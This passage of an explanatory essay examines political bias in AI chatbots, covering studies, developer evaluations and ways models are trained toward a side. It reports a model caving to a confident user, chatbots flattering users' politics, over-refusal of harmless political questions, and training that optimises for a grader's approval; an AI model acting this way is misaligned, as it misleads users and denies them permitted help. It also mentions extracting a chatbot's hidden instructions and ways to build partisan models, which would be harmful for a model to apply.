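Few people would deny that training an assistant involves values. But helpfulness, which works against a political lean, plays almost no part in the rest of the argument. A helpful assistant writes the essay a user asks for, whichever side it takes, so ChatGPT was unhelpful when it refused to argue for fossil fuels.

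Conservative critics object mainly to how developers interpret "harm" and "fairness". Both parties want to prevent harm, but they often disagree about who is being harmed. Opponents of abortion count the fetus as a victim, and supporters of long prison sentences are thinking of the people a released offender might attack. Fairness can mean applying the same rule to everyone or reducing inequalities between groups. Hagendorff's example of fairness in alignment is counteracting historical prejudice and avoiding reinforcing social inequality, which is closer to the second meaning. The critics have a point, because although harm and fairness aren't partisan concerns in themselves, a list of harms that covers slurs and leaves out crime or abortion favours one side.

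The psychological evidence adds little, because average personality differences between liberals and conservatives don't show which group is right about taxes, and developers don't train models on voters' personalities. Much of the evidence about governments is correlational, and Hagendorff describes one correlation, between Republican dominance and carbon emissions, as tentative.

Hagendorff also concedes that alignment leaves out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. This undermines the claim that the lean is inevitable. If it comes from a short list of values, developers could lengthen the list or tell the model to describe several moral outlooks without adopting one. Google, which also trains Gemini to avoid hate speech, appears to have done something like this with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test.

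Hagendorff would reply that real neutrality "implies moral relativism or indifference to harm". That seems wrong for most political questions. A civics teacher who won't tell a class how to vote on abortion may have firm views about it but think the students should decide for themselves.

In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman offers a more careful version of the comedian Stephen Colbert's line that "reality has a well-known liberal bias". Krugman writes that language models don't reveal reality, but that they usually summarise informed opinion well on subjects like climate and economic policy. He argues that these summaries look left-wing to Republicans because Republicans have taken positions contrary to informed opinion.

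### Training on truth alone

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether training for truthfulness is enough to produce a political lean. They studied reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all favoured left-leaning political statements. Because those preferences might include political ones, the researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

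The researchers used four sets of examples: facts about people and things from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and 4,000 obviously true or false statements written by language models. They removed political content, which made up about 2% of the misconceptions set and less than 1% of each of the others. They then trained three sizes of the Pythia base model on each set, producing 12 models, and had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic.

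The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left. Hagendorff cites this result as evidence that truthfulness moves models left, probably because liberals accept the scientific consensus on climate and public health.

The results for individual topics don't fit that explanation well. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall difference in reward between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, and an adjustment for each topic:

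lean on a topic = overall difference + adjustment for that topic

A negative result means that the models preferred the left-leaning statement. For climate change, it is −0.050 − 0.016 = −0.066.

| Topic | Lean | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 | Left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | Left |
| Climate change | −0.066 | Left |
| Taxation | +0.031 | Right |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | Right |

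The lean was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change. If scientific facts caused it, it should be strongest on climate change, where the evidence is clearest. The models also preferred the conservative position on the death penalty, and school science can't show whether that position is correct.

Something other than truth may therefore have caused the lean. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as fewer uses of "not". They trained a simple program using only short runs of words, and it reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but not for the other three sets. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive, although the researchers audited them for quality. Pythia may also have already leaned left, because it was trained on The Pile, the most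 left-leaning of the pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by training the same models to prefer something unrelated to truth, such as shorter sentences. If the models still scored left-leaning statements higher, truthfulness could not be the reason. Nobody seems to have published that control test or a replication with newer models. The original experiment shows that training on nonpolitical facts doesn't guarantee neutrality, but it doesn't show that the facts themselves are left-wing.

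### Grok's fact-checks on X

Fact-checks requested by social media users provide another kind of evidence. For part of 2025, X users could ask either Grok or a bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, whether a post was true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, so hostility toward Republicans among users doesn't obviously explain the difference.

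The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant gap. Versions of Grok that the researchers ran through the developer interface came closer to the human rate. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports newer figures from a revised version of the study. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, against 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok therefore agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, but this is a modest standard when professionals disagree on about four posts in ten.

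The philosopher Dan Williams discusses these results prominently in an essay on how AI will affect public opinion. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams sees Grok as proof of how hard it is to make a capable model serve an ideology, since Musk wanted an anti-woke chatbot but got one that mostly agrees with ChatGPT and Claude. Williams explains this by commercial incentives. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that a company hoping to profit from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" has reason to avoid highly partisan or false content. Williams calls the wider thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on personal use of the models.

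The partisan gap in Grok's verdicts may exist because Republican-leaning accounts post more falsehoods, or because Grok and the fact-checkers share a political bias that makes Republicans' posts look false.

Other research supports the first explanation. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people had both already rated Republicans' posts as less accurate. A 2021 study by Garrett and Bond, as summarised by the blog Codex Americana (2025), found that widely shared political claims tended to help liberals when true and conservatives when false. Grok also gave the same overall pattern as Perplexity, which is some further evidence because Grok's owner has complained for years about left-wing AI.

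But agreement between Grok and fact-checkers doesn't show that either is right, because language models learn from published fact-checks and from the same newspapers and reference works that fact-checkers consult. Some tests still score models on this agreement. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 claims, so a model that copied PolitiFact's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

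Fact-checkers also choose which statements to check, and their choices are uneven. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) compared 35,014 true and false statements checked by PolitiFact and Snopes. The false statements were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democratic politicians and 26.5% less likely to mention Republican ones. The false statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to favour Republicans. This could mean that false attacks on Democrats are especially common, or that fact-checkers look for them more often.

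Grok avoids this problem because it answers whatever users ask. In a sample of requests from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of posts as true when it gave a clear verdict. Professional fact-checkers rate as true only about 8% of the claims they select. However, Grok's users also choose which posts to check, and both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

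Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 posts, of which 100 on each side are false. Users ask a bot to check 90 of the false Republican posts and 90 of the true ones, but only 30 of the false Democratic posts and 72 of the true ones. A perfectly accurate bot would then rate 50% of the Republican posts it checked as false and 29% of the Democratic ones, even though the two sides were equally truthful. To rule out this selection effect, researchers would need to sample posts at random, hide who wrote them, and check them against primary records such as budgets and court filings.

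The accounts probably do differ in accuracy, given the evidence from several kinds of raters. The size of the difference is much less certain, and none of these studies can measure how truthful Republican or Democratic voters are in general.

### When experts and newspapers are wrong

The conservative argument is that a model can become biased without anyone intending it. Journalists, academics and officials in the United States are mostly left of centre, and they are less likely to notice an error that suits their politics. When they repeat the error, it enters thousands of articles. A model learns from these articles, finds more of them when it searches the web, and reports the error as fact because they agree. Critics quoted by Fox News similarly complain that chatbots draw on left-leaning news sources and neglect opposing views.

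The origin of Covid-19 illustrates the danger. In 2020 many scientists and news outlets dismissed a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory, but some American intelligence agencies later judged it the more likely explanation. A model that summarised expert opinion in 2020 would have treated an open question as settled. Williams also acknowledges this risk, warning that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous if people's sources of knowledge became less diverse.

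Just Facts, an American research group whose work is popular with conservatives, tried to measure such errors. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). The group wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood from the left or the right. One question was whether government funding per American college student had risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. It had risen by 31%, but Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell, counting only state and local money. Another was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country. It ranked fifth, but Donald Trump had said it spent the most.

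Agresti gives the scores as percentages. Those percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 questions concerned left-wing falsehoods and 33 concerned right-wing ones.

| Model | Correct on right-wing falsehoods | Correct on left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 31 of 33 (94%) | 50 of 67 (75%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 33 (91%) | 51 of 67 (76%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 of 33 (91%) | 54 of 67 (81%) |
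| Grok 4.3 | 24 of 33 (73%) | 56 of 67 (84%) |

The method has strengths. Just Facts wrote its analysis plan before creating the accounts, revised it after comments from three academics, and published the questions and replies. It also used new accounts, so earlier conversations could not lead the chatbots to say what the user wanted to hear.

The main weakness is that Just Facts wrote both the questions and the answers, and had no way to make the two sets equally difficult. If the 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods were harder, every neutral model would appear to lean left. Only ChatGPT's gap between the two sets was statistically significant. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four got the same questions. ChatGPT did better than Grok on right-wing falsehoods and worse on left-wing ones, and question difficulty alone can't easily explain both results.

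The models may also have had access to the answers, which would have raised their scores, perhaps unevenly. Many of the questions came from Just Facts' website, and both Grok and Claude cited the site as a source.

Some of the disputed answers also depend on definitions. One question was in what share of households with children a child goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". All four models correctly answered less than 1%. But the claim that far more children go hungry at some point during a year doesn't contradict that figure.

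Just Facts' own judgement on vaccines is open to challenge. In a follow-up question, it asked Claude whether total deaths in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials were higher among people who got the vaccine or the placebo. Claude answered that they were higher among the vaccinated, when they were about the same, and added that later evidence strongly supported the vaccines. Just Facts called the addition a falsehood because randomised trials are better evidence than observational studies. Randomised trials generally are better evidence, but only about one participant in a thousand died in these, so they were too small to detect a moderate effect on deaths. Only the much larger studies that followed could do that. When Just Facts objected, Claude gave in and thanked it for the correction, which shows how easily a confident user can talk a model out of a reasonable answer.

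The test still gives some support to the conservative complaint. Leading models repeat some left-wing errors, and ChatGPT seems to repeat them more readily than right-wing ones. The test gives less support to the idea that a right-leaning model would be more accurate. With the two sets of questions weighted equally, Grok scored 78% overall and the other three models scored between 84% and 86%.

Forum AI's larger test of the same four chatbots on news questions also found no simple relationship between political lean and accuracy. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that when answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left and those from Grok mostly favoured the right. But the three chatbots that leaned left differed widely in overall accuracy. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reported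 scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini and 58.9% for Claude, which was only slightly more accurate than Grok at 57.1%.

### What balance means for different questions

Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and balance disappears when a model treats questions of fact differently from questions of value. The death penalty, for example, raises both kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | A balanced answer |
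|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Have American courts sentenced innocent people to death? | States the fact (they have), whichever side it helps |
| Contested fact | Does the death penalty deter murder? | Describes the competing evidence and how strong it is |
| Value | Should a state execute murderers? | Gives each side's best case without choosing for the user |

On settled facts, giving both sides equal space is false balance, because it makes a refuted claim look credible. Hagendorff is right that a model that did this would seem more neutral only by being less honest. An accurate model may also have to correct one party more often than the other. If Republican politicians made 60 false claims in a month and Democratic politicians made 40, then 60% of the model's corrections would concern Republicans, which would not be evidence of bias. The model would be biased if it demanded stronger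 evidence from one party than from the other.

On contested facts, balance means reporting the evidence in proportion to its strength. If nine careful studies point one way and one points the other, describing one study from each side creates false balance. Leaving out the dissenting study is also misleading because it creates false certainty, as in the treatment of the laboratory-leak theory in 2020. Wikipedia offers a workable standard for such subjects. As Prospect describes it, an article is neutral when it is fair enough to survive challenges from several viewpoints.

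Hagendorff's argument is most wrong about values. A model can't be inaccurate about whether retribution justifies an execution, so it can present both views without being any less honest. It can still accurately describe what each side believes and the probable effects of each policy.

People will disagree about which questions are settled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) observes that the American left and right increasingly differ over basic facts, and concludes that no chatbot can give neutral answers that satisfy everyone. That is probably true, but a developer can be fair without satisfying everyone. It can ask people from both parties to judge the strength of the evidence for a claim before they learn which side it helps, and then hold the model to the same threshold for every claim.

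As with climate, a single question can combine fact and value. A user who asks whether child hunger is a serious problem in the United States is asking how many children go hungry, how to define hunger, and how much hunger a rich country should tolerate. A good answer would give both the daily figure and the higher figure for a whole year. It would then explain why some people want the government to do more and others prefer to rely on charities and economic growth.

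## What do the large developers do to make a model even-handed, and does it work?

A developer who corrects one bias can create another, as Google found in February 2024. It had just let its Gemini app make pictures of people. The app drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it seemed to refuse to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Musk called Google "woke". About three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

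In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because it has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as soldiers of a particular historical army. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which would explain the refusals.

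Google wanted Gemini to vary the people in its pictures when a request left their ethnicity open, and otherwise to follow the request or the history. Its tuning taught Gemini only the first part. A test that measured only variety would have counted the Black Vikings as a success. Raghavan wrote that Google never meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and nothing in the episode contradicts this. But critics could fairly answer that a tester might have found the unequal refusals before the launch by asking for a picture of a Black family and then one of a white family.

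### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's method for measuring political bias, published in November 2025, uses this kind of swap. A tester sends the model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about the Democrats' healthcare policy and one about the Republicans'. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, research summaries, direct questions about the model's opinion and funny stories.

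A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the two answers together. It scores even-handedness by checking whether they have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges the other side and whether the tested model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
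| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is less fair than it looks, because Claude was given a system prompt describing much the same behaviour that earns a high score on the test, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. But Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest, so a model can do well on this test without special instructions.

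A model can also score well without presenting both sides in every answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Many of the requests are for one side's case, so an answer without counterarguments may be what the user wanted, and the model can still be even-handed if it argues the other side equally well when asked.

Anthropic uses "character training" as well as the system prompt to produce this behaviour. It writes descriptions of traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers closer to them. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. The company wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise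 and support.

The traits can conflict with the test. One trait is that Claude should not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but the test includes requests for persuasive essays, and refusals count as faults. A model would refuse too often if it took the trait literally, but could write propaganda for anyone who asked if it ignored the trait. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it often revises the traits.

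Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, the number of failures fell from about 69 to 23. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from funny stories that argue for a position and from requests to convince the user of something, where Mythos 5 apparently still treated the two sides differently.

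In October, Anthropic reported 99% for three more models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run news site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic found the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as 90%, so the test can't confirm the 99% figure, but it does suggest that Claude's good results don't depend entirely on Claude's grading. When the site repeated some pairs, it found stronger evidence of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

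### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation tests how a model responds when the user's question is slanted. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The "conservative charged" version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the "liberal charged" one asks about funding "racist border militarization". The other two versions are milder, one liberal and one conservative.

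The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, facts and choice of viewpoints should stay the same across the five versions. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each answer for five kinds of bias and gives an overall score from 0 (none) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI wrote reference answers to check the grader.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones. The models may lean left, and so be more likely to echo anger in a progressive question. Or the liberal questions may have been more strongly worded, since the strength of two charged questions can't be matched exactly.

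The scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.1 could mean that every answer was slightly slanted, or that one answer in ten was as biased as possible and the rest were perfect. OpenAI's reference answers didn't score zero, so part of any score reflects the strictness of the grading.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political answers were biased. The same rate would mean 100,000 biased answers in every billion.

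The rules behind the test are in the Model Spec, under a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together". ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. It should cover the main perspectives wherever "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asks for only one side. The evaluation doesn't count a one-sided answer as bias if the user asked for it, but it does count refusing a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts. Someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is a large part of what the parties disagree about on subjects such as transgender medicine. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which may help it decide.

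Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the evaluation's details don't match the company's talk of objectivity. The criticism has some force, because two of the five kinds of bias concern whether the model dismisses or amplifies the user's opinion. A chatbot could do neither and still get its facts from one side. But flattering an angry user is also a political problem, and another of the five kinds, one-sided coverage, concerns the content of the answer.

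### Meta's promise of fewer refusals

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading language models had historically leaned left on disputed topics, and blamed the training data on the internet. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Unequal refusals, where the model helps one side but not the other, were below 1%. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok. It didn't give the actual rates for this last result, so the drop could have been from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

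Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that fewer refusals were an achievement, and said in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) that refusals are "an important part of building a model". Refusals can be important when the request is for help with a crime. But critics of woke chatbots had complained about a different kind, such as refusing to explain one party's view of immigration, which protects nobody.

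A model that answers more questions has more chances to answer badly. GLAAD, an American gay-rights organisation, complained that Llama 4 had mentioned conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, as an approach that "some individuals explore", and had recommended several providers. Llama 4 did add that the treatment was controversial. Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025) linked the answer to Meta's effort to correct the left lean, but that link is a guess, since a model can pick up such a suggestion from web text. Whether a therapy works and whether it hurts patients are questions of fact, and a user who is told only that it is controversial doesn't learn what the evidence is.

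Anthropic's test later that year produced much worse results for Llama 4 than Meta had reported. Llama 4 refused 9% of the requests, more than any other model in the comparison. The two companies used different questions, and Anthropic asked for essays and stories as well as answers, so both figures may be right. Llama 4's low even-handedness score also depended partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 was the grader instead, and the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

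### Telling the model to be neutral

Instructing a model to be neutral takes almost no effort. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this in their study of perceived slant, readers found the new answers less biased and trusted them more. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that "states remain divided on its use". The instruction reduced the perceived left lean, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

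An instruction to be even-handed does improve a model's answers, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so any lean can return when the instruction is missing. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own views, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. A newspaper could have good reasons to do that, but its readers may not know it has done so.

Hall also warned, in an interview with Harrison, that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. If a chatbot always concludes that a question is complex and opinion is divided, people who want urgent change may take that as an argument for leaving things alone. Hall advised companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about. After OpenAI responded to the study, the three researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they understood companies were trying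 to be neutral, but that users weren't yet seeing the results.

### What each kind of neutrality costs

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no developer can make a model fully neutral. A moderate view is itself a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer, because there is randomness in how it picks words.

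They don't conclude that developers should give up. Neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways of approximating it.

| Applies to | Technique | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusing | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Giving related facts instead of an answer | Confuses the user, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
| One answer | Presenting every reasonable view | Long answers, and weak claims can look as good as strong ones |
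| One answer | Labelling the answer's slant | A slanted answer can persuade people even with a label |
| One model | Treating all users and topics alike | No room for personal needs |
| One model | Mirroring each user's politics | Confirms what the user already thinks |
| One model | Publishing the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| All models | Offering many models with different slants | Contradictory answers, and some models may spread falsehoods |

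Refusing political questions is easy to understand, and it treats both sides alike if the model refuses both. It does the most harm when the question has a clear answer. Someone who asks what rights tenants or immigrants have needs the information, and is worse off if the model declines because the topic is political.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on having their models present several views, which gives users more to work with. But it is hard to decide which views are reasonable. In a small test of models that their makers have since replaced, Fisher and colleagues asked 48 questions from the United Nations' declaration of human rights and wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided about one in six and presented several views on about two thirds. A model that presents several views on whether slavery is wrong is too neutral. However, the declaration also includes rights to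 social security and paid holidays, and a libertarian could fairly object to a chatbot that treats those as beyond dispute.

If there were many models with different slants, no company would have to find the neutral answer. People could choose a conservative, progressive or libertarian chatbot as they choose a newspaper. Hall sees the attraction, because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But *AI’s Political Architecture*, in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, also warns of a "billionaire-controlled media ecosystem" in which a few owners decide the slants. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, fears that users would seek out the AI that agrees with them and become more polarised. It prefers models that are accurate on facts and neutral between lawful opinions, monitored by independent groups.

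The approach also needs models with different slants, but in 2025 Fisher and colleagues found that most models leaned the same way. Few users can compare slants that companies don't publish. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's biases by type, such as economic and social, and where its training data came from. This would be more useful than one overall score, but somebody would still have to choose the tests behind it.

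### Where company scores and outside tests disagree

Companies' own figures suggest that political bias is now rare, but outside tests often find more of it. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's evaluation, while readers in the Stanford study rated xAI's earlier models as the second most left-leaning. OpenAI estimated the rate of bias at 0.01%, but the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its answers. Even allowing for the Post's 30-word limit, the gap is very large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of Anthropic's requests but repeatedly refused the political quizzes in the test that Brookings described.

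These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests give models different tasks. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but favour abolition whenever a user asks an open question about it. It would pass every pair of essay requests, but readers of its ordinary answers would still see a lean. Anthropic's set of paired prompts includes some questions about the model's own opinion, but every pair counts equally, so a fault confined to one kind of task has little effect on the total score.

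The companies' tests also have large gaps. OpenAI excludes answers that use web search, although Convovo's study of election recommendations found that what GPT-6.1 Sol searched for was part of the problem. Anthropic tests single replies on mostly American topics, so it can't detect a lean that builds up over a long conversation. A model could therefore score well and still be less willing to criticise repressive governments, as the Oversight Board found with models from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

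Commercial pressure is another reason for caution about companies' own results. Companies have little reason to publicise an evaluation on which they do badly, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". These incentives don't make the results false, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

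### Why a model can be a poor judge of its own lean

Using a model as the grader makes it possible to check thousands of answers, but the grader may share the faults it is meant to detect. For example, if an answer on the death penalty leaves out victims' families, a grader whose training produced the same bias may rate the answer as complete.

Anthropic compared Claude's grades with GPT-5's to reduce this risk, and the two agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Claude and GPT-5 agreed more often than that, but only by 10 percentage points.

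Agreement between graders also can't reveal a fault that both share. If ten of 100 pairs have a slant that conservative readers would notice but neither grader does, both graders pass all ten, agree perfectly on them, and the final score is ten points too high. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models are more consistent. Models are more consistent, but some of the disagreement between people may be political, and a consistent grader doesn't show it.

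Graders may also exaggerate a left lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, so as graders they might miss a far-right lean. Classifying news articles is a different task from comparing two essays, but these results give little reason to trust a model's judgement of where the centre is.

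Fisher and colleagues' own test has a similar weakness. GPT-4o classified the answers of four models, including its own, and its answers came out closest to what the researchers wanted. When two people checked a sample of its classifications, the agreement rate was 75%. GPT-4o may have been the best of the four, but a different grader would have made that more convincing.

The risk grows when a company also uses its test to guide training, as OpenAI does. Each round of training makes the model better at satisfying the grader, whether or not readers see an improvement. Hall suggested a compromise to Harrison in which companies would regularly survey small groups of users and train a grader to predict their reactions. Such a grader would depend on readers of both parties instead of the company's own model, but it would also learn those readers' biases.

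## How is a model trained to take a chosen political side?

Giving a chatbot a chosen political side can be cheap. In early 2023 David Rozado made a conservative version of an OpenAI model for less than $300. The four main methods, from cheapest to most expensive, are writing a partisan system prompt, fine-tuning the model on one side's writing, using preference training to reward one side's answers, and continuing the model's pretraining on partisan text. Researchers can also alter a model's internal calculations while it answers.

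### Partisan instructions

A partisan system prompt takes almost no effort to add and works immediately. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the lean disappears when the operator deletes the instruction, but the effect can be strong. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 just by adding instructions before each message. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass Test. The conservative version refused on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

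Gab, the right-wing social network, has given its chatbots instructions that go well beyond a conservative viewpoint. In early 2024 it offered 91 chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that prompts designed to reveal the instructions of Arya, the default character, produced a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated." That claim is false regardless of political outlook. According to the Antisemitism Research Center, which described Gab's chatbot as a fringe tool, the chatbot also endorsed the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children in replies to X users in 2025.

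Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, boasted that year that Arya alone reliably scored as right-wing on the Political Compass, according to FCAS, a foundation that campaigns against antisemitism. Yet in the Washington Post's test in 2026, half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model in between, but the same model could also have produced both results, because a model can pick conservative options on a quiz and still produce the more common left-leaning arguments when it answers in its own words.

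The makers of the Tusk web browser sell a milder product, GIPPR, named after Ronald Reagan. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* described it at launch as powered by ChatGPT. Its founder, Jeff Bermant, disliked ChatGPT's answers about teaching young children about gender identity and wanted conservatives to be able to use AI without "being canceled or shamed", The Daily Wire reported. When asked about Joe Biden, GIPPR gave an unfavourable opinion, but it also introduced itself as a "right conservative AI", which told users its slant.

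The company's later press release, distributed by MarketersMEDIA (2025), says that GIPPR's training data included conservative speeches, think-tank papers and news. A chatbot that runs on another company's model can get its politics from instructions, training or both, and the source can't be identified from its answers.

### Rozado's three models

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the political lean remains regardless of later instructions, unless someone retrains the model. Fine-tuning also takes surprisingly little text.

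Rozado built the first version of RightWingGPT from Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) reports that the training set had 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. An earlier account by Rozado, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489 longer answers. Another OpenAI model rephrased the questions to create more examples.

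For RightWingGPT, Rozado chose views roughly opposite to those of ChatGPT, which 14 of 15 political tests had classified as left-leaning. The chosen views included support for traditional family values, low taxes, larger defence budgets and giving up some civil liberties for protection from crime. Many libertarians would reject the last two, so these views represented one kind of conservatism among several. The model consistently gave right-of-centre answers on tests that Rozado had kept out of the training set.

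In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) built a second set of models on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This time, most of the named sources were ordinary magazines and books.

| Model | Sources | Text samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
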